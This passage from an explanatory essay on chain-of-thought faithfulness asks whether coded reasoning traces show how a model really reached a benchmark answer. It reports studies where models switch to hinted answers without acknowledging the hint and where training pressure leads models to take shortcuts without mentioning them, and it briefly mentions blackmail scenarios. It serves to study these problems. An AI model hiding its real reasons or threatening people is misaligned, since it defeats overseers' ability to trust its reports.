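Almost any two coders would label this Subtract, Divide, Accept, Answer. To conclude that the model solved the item as intended, the developer has to establish four claims:

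1. Coders label the text reliably.
2. Each code names a process that took place in the model. The model divided 15 by 3, and did not merely write a sentence about dividing.
3. That process produced the answer. The model had not already settled on 5 in some other way.
4. It is the process that the benchmark is meant to test.

Agreement between coders supports only the first claim. The coders read the same words, so their kappa would be just as high if the model had recalled the answer from its training data and written out some algebra to go with it. The second and third claims are about the model and need evidence other than the codes. The fourth claim depends on what the benchmark is for, as it does with human solvers. If a model found the answer by testing the options and reported this accurately, the first three claims would hold, but the item would not have measured algebra.

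### No verbalization theory for models

Ericsson and Simon's theory connects what human solvers say to what they are thinking, so a researcher can infer that a student who says "fifteen over three" was attending to those numbers.

A model writes its trace one token at a time and calculates each token from all the text so far. Most of that calculation never appears as words, and researchers have no established theory that predicts in general which parts will. A missing Divide is therefore hard to interpret. A Divide that does appear is also hard to interpret, because models learn from huge numbers of worked solutions and can write a division step whether or not they need it.

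An orderly sequence of codes is also weaker evidence when a model, rather than a person, wrote the text. Li, Kargupta and colleagues compared traces from people and models and found that people's traces became incoherent when their answers were wrong, while models' traces stayed highly coherent. The coded elements also predicted correctness better for people than for models.

### Hints that change the answer

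One way to test the third claim is to plant a cause and check whether it appears in the trace. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions and examined the cases in which a hint influenced the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces acknowledged the hint in only 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek-R1's in 39%. The traces that left the hint out were longer than those that acknowledged it, so a longer trace is not necessarily more complete. When reinforcement learning led models to exploit hints more, their traces mentioned this less than 2% of the time.

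Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, recounts these results and extends the experiment to 12 open models and 498 questions. The procedure was:

1. The model answers the plain question.
2. It answers again with a hint pointing to a wrong option. For example, the hint may say that a Stanford professor favors that option, or that someone obtained the answer key without permission.
3. The hint counts as an influence only if the model switches to the hinted option from a different one.
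4. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, reads the trace and judges whether the answer depended on the hint.

Five of the hints added text to the question and produced 10,276 switches. The judge found an acknowledgment in 69.7% of these switches, and the rate for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%.

These percentages depend heavily on who codes the traces. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, compared the judge with a more lenient method, which searched for keywords and sent the remaining traces to a panel of three models:

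| Hint | Switches | Acknowledged (keywords and panel) | Acknowledged (judge) | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A professor favors this option | 2,034 | 97.3% | 53.9% | 0.06 |
| The model chose it before | 650 | 68.6% | 35.5% | 0.11 |
| A tag gives it as the answer | 1,531 | 60.4% | 69.9% | 0.36 |
| The automatic grader expects it | 2,829 | 80.6% | 77.7% | 0.42 |
| Someone obtained the answer key | 3,232 | 88.4% | 79.4% | 0.35 |

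For the professor hint, the lenient method counted 883 acknowledgments that the judge rejected, while the judge found only 2 that the lenient method missed. A trace that reads "The professor says B, but let me work it out" mentions the hint without admitting that it affected the answer. The lenient method's keyword search counts this as an acknowledgment, but the judge may not. The two methods also rank the models differently, with Qwen3.5-27B first under the lenient method and seventh under the judge. Nobody coded a sample by hand, so we cannot tell which method is closer to a careful human reading.

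DeepSeek-R1's results vary just as much. It scored 39% in Chen's experiment, and 75% or 95% in Young's, depending on the method. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, got 59%, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model not trained to reason. Young's hints were more explicit than Chen's, which probably explains some of the difference. In every experiment, the model sometimes switched answers without acknowledging why, but a developer could not apply any of these rates to another benchmark.

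Some traces that seem to leave out a hint's influence may come from runs where the model switched answers by accident. Young's sixth hint only moved the wrong option to the top of the list, and models switched to that option in 186 of 5,976 runs. If as many accidental switches happened with the hint about the model's earlier choice, they would make up 186 of its 650 cases, and the judge's acknowledgment rate among the rest would be about 50% instead of 35.5%.

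These hints all point to wrong answers, but a benchmark developer mostly wants to know about right ones. Young cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1, while solving 445 logic puzzles, acknowledged 94.6% of the harmful hints but fewer than 2% of the helpful ones. If that pattern is general, coders will usually find no sign of a cue that led a model to the right option.

Final answers reveal even less than traces. A rough keyword count found acknowledgments of hints in about 87.5% of the traces from the models Young tested, but in only 28.6% of their final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. This is another reason to code closed models' hidden reasoning as "cannot tell".

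### Training that changes what the model writes

A student may tidy up their reasoning for an interviewer, but a company can train a model's written reasoning directly. This can happen by accident. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for shortcuts reached the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results:

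- Open discussion of shortcuts, measured by the frequency of terms associated with them, fell by 61%.
- Features of the solutions that suggest a shortcut became 26% more common.
- The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

The frequency of the terms stayed about the same in a comparable run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, so the penalty probably caused the drop.

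A researcher who coded only the traces would have concluded that shortcuts had become much rarer, and a second coder would have agreed. If the 26% increase reflects the number of shortcuts, for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end. The model mentioned about 89 of the first group and 80 of the second, a fall of only 10%. Most of the 61% drop would then come from the model using fewer of the counted terms when it did mention a shortcut, so counting terms would exaggerate even the decline in disclosed shortcuts.

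Keeping penalties away from the written reasoning may not prevent such changes. In the small experiments described in *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* ("CoT" is short for chain of thought, another name for the trace), models penalized for mentioning a form of cheating in their final output also stopped mentioning it in their traces. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that Anthropic made the same mistake as Google, and warns that later models could inherit misleading reasoning if they learn from the affected models' traces.

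The same thing could happen with the equation item. If a company penalized phrases like "let me try the options" during training, a model might learn to test the options without writing about it and fill the trace with algebra. Benchmark developers seldom know enough about a model's training to rule this out.

### Tasks that need written steps

Traces are better evidence when the model could not have solved the problem without them. METR (2025) describes experiments by Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind in which traces were more faithful when the model needed them to complete its task. A model can do only a limited amount of calculation before producing each token. If a problem needs more, the model can write down an intermediate result and use it later.

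*Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) follows a model through such a problem, which is to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The correct answer is 19. Each of the five base-16 digits corresponds to four binary digits, but the first 6 is 0110 and its leading zero does not count. The model started with 20, which is 5 × 4 without dropping that zero. In its thirteenth sentence, it decided to convert the number to decimal. It got 419,430 and calculated from this that the number has 19 binary digits. It then noticed the conflict with 20, rechecked both conversions and found the mistake about the leading zero.

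This model probably would not have reached 19 without the text, since its first idea was 20. Codes for planning, calculating and checking would therefore describe steps that the answer depended on. The equation item is different because a current model can almost certainly answer it without writing anything. A developer can sort benchmark items by whether the model needs a trace by having it answer every item without one. If the model gets an item wrong without a trace but solves it with one, the written steps probably helped produce the answer.

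Newer designs may reduce the number of benchmark items that a model can't solve without writing out its steps. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) quotes a report that OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth", a technique for reasoning outside the usual sequence of written steps. A model that can calculate more between words can solve harder problems without writing anything down.

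### Whether "let me check" marks a check

Coders often rely on phrases such as "wait" and "let me check", but a model may write these only because the traces it learned from usually have a check at that point. A real check can change what happens next. In the invented trace, a solver who was checking would have gone back if 3x + 5 had come to 23. When the check succeeds, as it does there, the text looks the same whether or not the model was really checking. This makes it hard to interpret a figure like the 56% of Qwen-3-32B's text on grade-school problems that ThinkARM coded as Verify.

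These phrases sometimes mark real reconsideration. In the binary problem, rechecking resolved a real conflict. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) also found that "Wait" appeared 30% less often when a prompt contained a hint. The word therefore seems related to how readily the model reconsiders, but a coder who saw only the trace would not know that a hint had made reconsidering less likely.

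The developer can test whether "Let me check" introduces a real check by changing the line before it from "so x = 5" to "so x = 6" and letting the model continue from the phrase. If the model writes that 3 times 6 plus 5 is 23 and goes back, it was checking on that run. If it writes 20 and moves on, no check took place, although a coder following the definition of Accept could still use that code. The test needs to be repeated many times because a model may check on some runs and not on others.

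### Deleting and replacing sentences

Changing one line is an example of a more general approach, which is to alter the trace and see whether the answer changes. Lanham and colleagues introduced several such tests in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023). The table applies the four that *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) summarises to the equation item:

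| Test | Change to the invented trace | Result if the model relies on what the trace says |
|---|---|---|
| Early answering | Ask for the answer with no trace | The model may choose a different option |
| Adding mistakes | Write "so 3x = 18" | The model answers 6 |
| Paraphrasing | Write "take 5 away from each side" | The answer stays the same |
| Filler | Replace the steps with meaningless tokens | The model may choose a different option |

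A model that can do the item without a trace would be certain to pass only the paraphrasing test. Solving the item without a trace would show that the model did not need the written steps, but it might still use them when they are there, as an adult might when writing out an easy sum. The test with the mistake is more informative. If the model still answers 5, the developer should read what it wrote next to see whether it ignored the line or noticed and corrected the error. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) relays Parcalabescu and Frank's broader objection that such tests measure whether a model's outputs are consistent, not how the model works internally.

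Handwritten edits to a trace can also mislead because the model would not have written them itself. Macar and colleagues compared such edits with replacement sentences that the same model generated at the same point. In scenarios where a model might threaten to expose private information, handwritten sentences of doubt or caution had little effect on what it did. The model's own sentences with similar meanings had much larger effects, and some eliminated the threats. A small effect from a handwritten mistake is therefore weak evidence that the trace does not matter.

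Resampling avoids handwritten text. Bogdan and colleagues applied it to 20 traces, averaging 144 sentences, by a small model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. A language model had already coded the sentences into eight categories. For each sentence, the researchers took these steps:

1. Cut the trace just before the sentence and have the model continue 100 times.
2. Keep the continuations whose next sentence has a different meaning from the original.
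3. Have the model continue 100 times with the original sentence in place.
4. Compare the final answers from the two sets.

They measured the difference as a KL divergence, which is 0 when two sets of answers have the same distribution. Suppose 90% of the continuations with a sentence reach the right answer and 10% reach the same wrong answer, but without the sentence 40% reach the right answer and 60% reach that wrong one. The sentence's importance is then 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.9) + 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.1) = 0.75.

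Planning and backtracking sentences had more effect on the answer than sentences containing recalled facts or calculations. When the researchers instead interrupted the model and forced it to answer, calculations seemed the most important. This is probably because a calculation often follows from an earlier plan. If the trace already contains a plan to convert a number to decimal, the model will usually do the conversion even if the researchers remove the first attempt.

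For the equation item, resampling would give almost every sentence an importance near zero. If 99% of continuations answer 5 with the Divide sentence and 97% do without it, its importance is about 0.01 (assuming the rest all give the same wrong answer). The model may still have used the division, since the importance would be low if another route could lead to the same option. Bogdan and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing questions that the model got right 25% to 75% of the time.

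They also measured how sentences affect later sentences, which is more useful for an easy item. Suppose the model divides by 3 in 96% of continuations when it has written "so 3x = 15", but in only 20% when it has written something else. The 76-point difference would show that writing the subtraction led the model to write the division, but not that the division produced the 5.

Deleting a sentence once may not show whether it mattered, because the model can make the same point later. Macar and colleagues resampled the reasoning repeatedly until the idea stayed out of the whole trace. In a scenario where models sometimes resort to blackmail, sentences about the model's survival disappeared after about one to four attempts, and removing them hardly changed the decision (an importance of 0.001 to 0.003). Sentences that planned the blackmail affected the decision more. Coders could agree perfectly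 that a model gave survival as its reason and still be wrong about why it acted. To test Divide in the same way, the developer would have to remove every later mention of dividing and see whether the model still reached 5.

Macar and colleagues also used resampling to examine hints that a model never mentioned. They took 40 questions on which a hint made the hinted answer at least 10 percentage points more likely, and for each question chose one trace that gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then copied the opening sentences of each trace into a prompt without the hint and let the model finish. The more sentences they copied, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, and the increase was usually gradual. The hint had slightly biased many ordinary steps, such as which fact to recall. So the written steps did influence the answer, as the third claim requires, but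 the codes would not show what had biased the choice of steps.

### Changing the item

The developer can also leave the trace alone and alter the question. Each change to the equation item tests a different explanation:

- **Use an unusual number system.** If every number is in base 7, "20" means fourteen, so 3x = 9 and the right option is 3. A model that answers 5 has probably relied on the familiar version of the equation.
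- **Remove the options.** If the model gets many similar equations right with options but wrong without them, it was relying on the options, whatever its traces contain.
- **Replace 20 with a letter.** The answer to 3x + 5 = c is (c − 5)/3. If the model has to write this itself, it cannot get there by testing four numbers.

A model that passes all three tests can solve such equations by algebra, but it may not have done so on the original item. Failure is easier to interpret, because if a model writes perfect algebra for the original item but often fails once the options are removed, that algebra probably did not produce its answers. Li, Kargupta and colleagues point out that models can master complex skills and still fail on simple variants of a problem, so the developer should run these tests rather than assume the model would pass.

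Researchers can combine altered items with resampling. *Flying Pigs, FaR and Beyond* (2025) examined problems whose premises contradict a model's knowledge of the world. The most influential sentences were mainly those that recalled facts or expressed uncertainty, which suggests that this knowledge was distracting the models. When a prompt had the models first acknowledge that the premises were counterfactual, planning and calculation became more influential and accuracy improved. The codes, the measured influence of the sentences and the answers all fit the same explanation, and together they are much stronger evidence for it than the codes alone.

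### Comparing the codes with activity inside the model

The second claim is about processes inside the model, which researchers can look for in its activations, the numbers it computes as it processes and generates text. Jeong and colleagues trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to identify their eight coded operations from activations, and tested it on spans left out of its training data. They scored it by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random span of one operation above a random span of another, where 0.5 is chance. For Qwen3-8B, the probe scored 0.937, compared with 0.849 for a classifier given only the words and 0.718 for one given only the span's position in the trace.

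The activations therefore contain information about the operation that word counts do not capture. In the network's middle layers, the same word also had different activations depending on the operation around it. Blocking the model's access to the 30 tokens before a span weakened the match with the coded operation, so the preceding reasoning contributes to the pattern.

This is some support for the second claim, but the probe may detect what the text is about rather than what produced it. A model that had already settled on 5 could still represent "divide by 3" as algebra while writing it. The probe also worked almost as well on spans with factual errors as on comparable spans without them (0.955 and 0.971), so it can detect arithmetic even when it is wrong. Jeong and colleagues describe their codes as approximate labels for what the text expresses, not as the true states of the model. None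 of the eight operations is checking, so their results cannot show what "let me check" means.

For the equation item, a high score for algebraic manipulation on "Divide by 3" would show that the activations fit the code. To test whether the division produced the answer, the developer could probe the activations for the 5. If the probe detected it while the model was still reading the question, the model had probably found the answer before it wrote any algebra. If the 5 appeared only after "3x = 15", the developer could block the model's access to that line, a method Bogdan and colleagues also used, and see whether 5 became less likely. A drop would connect the subtraction to the answer much more directly than a Subtract code can.
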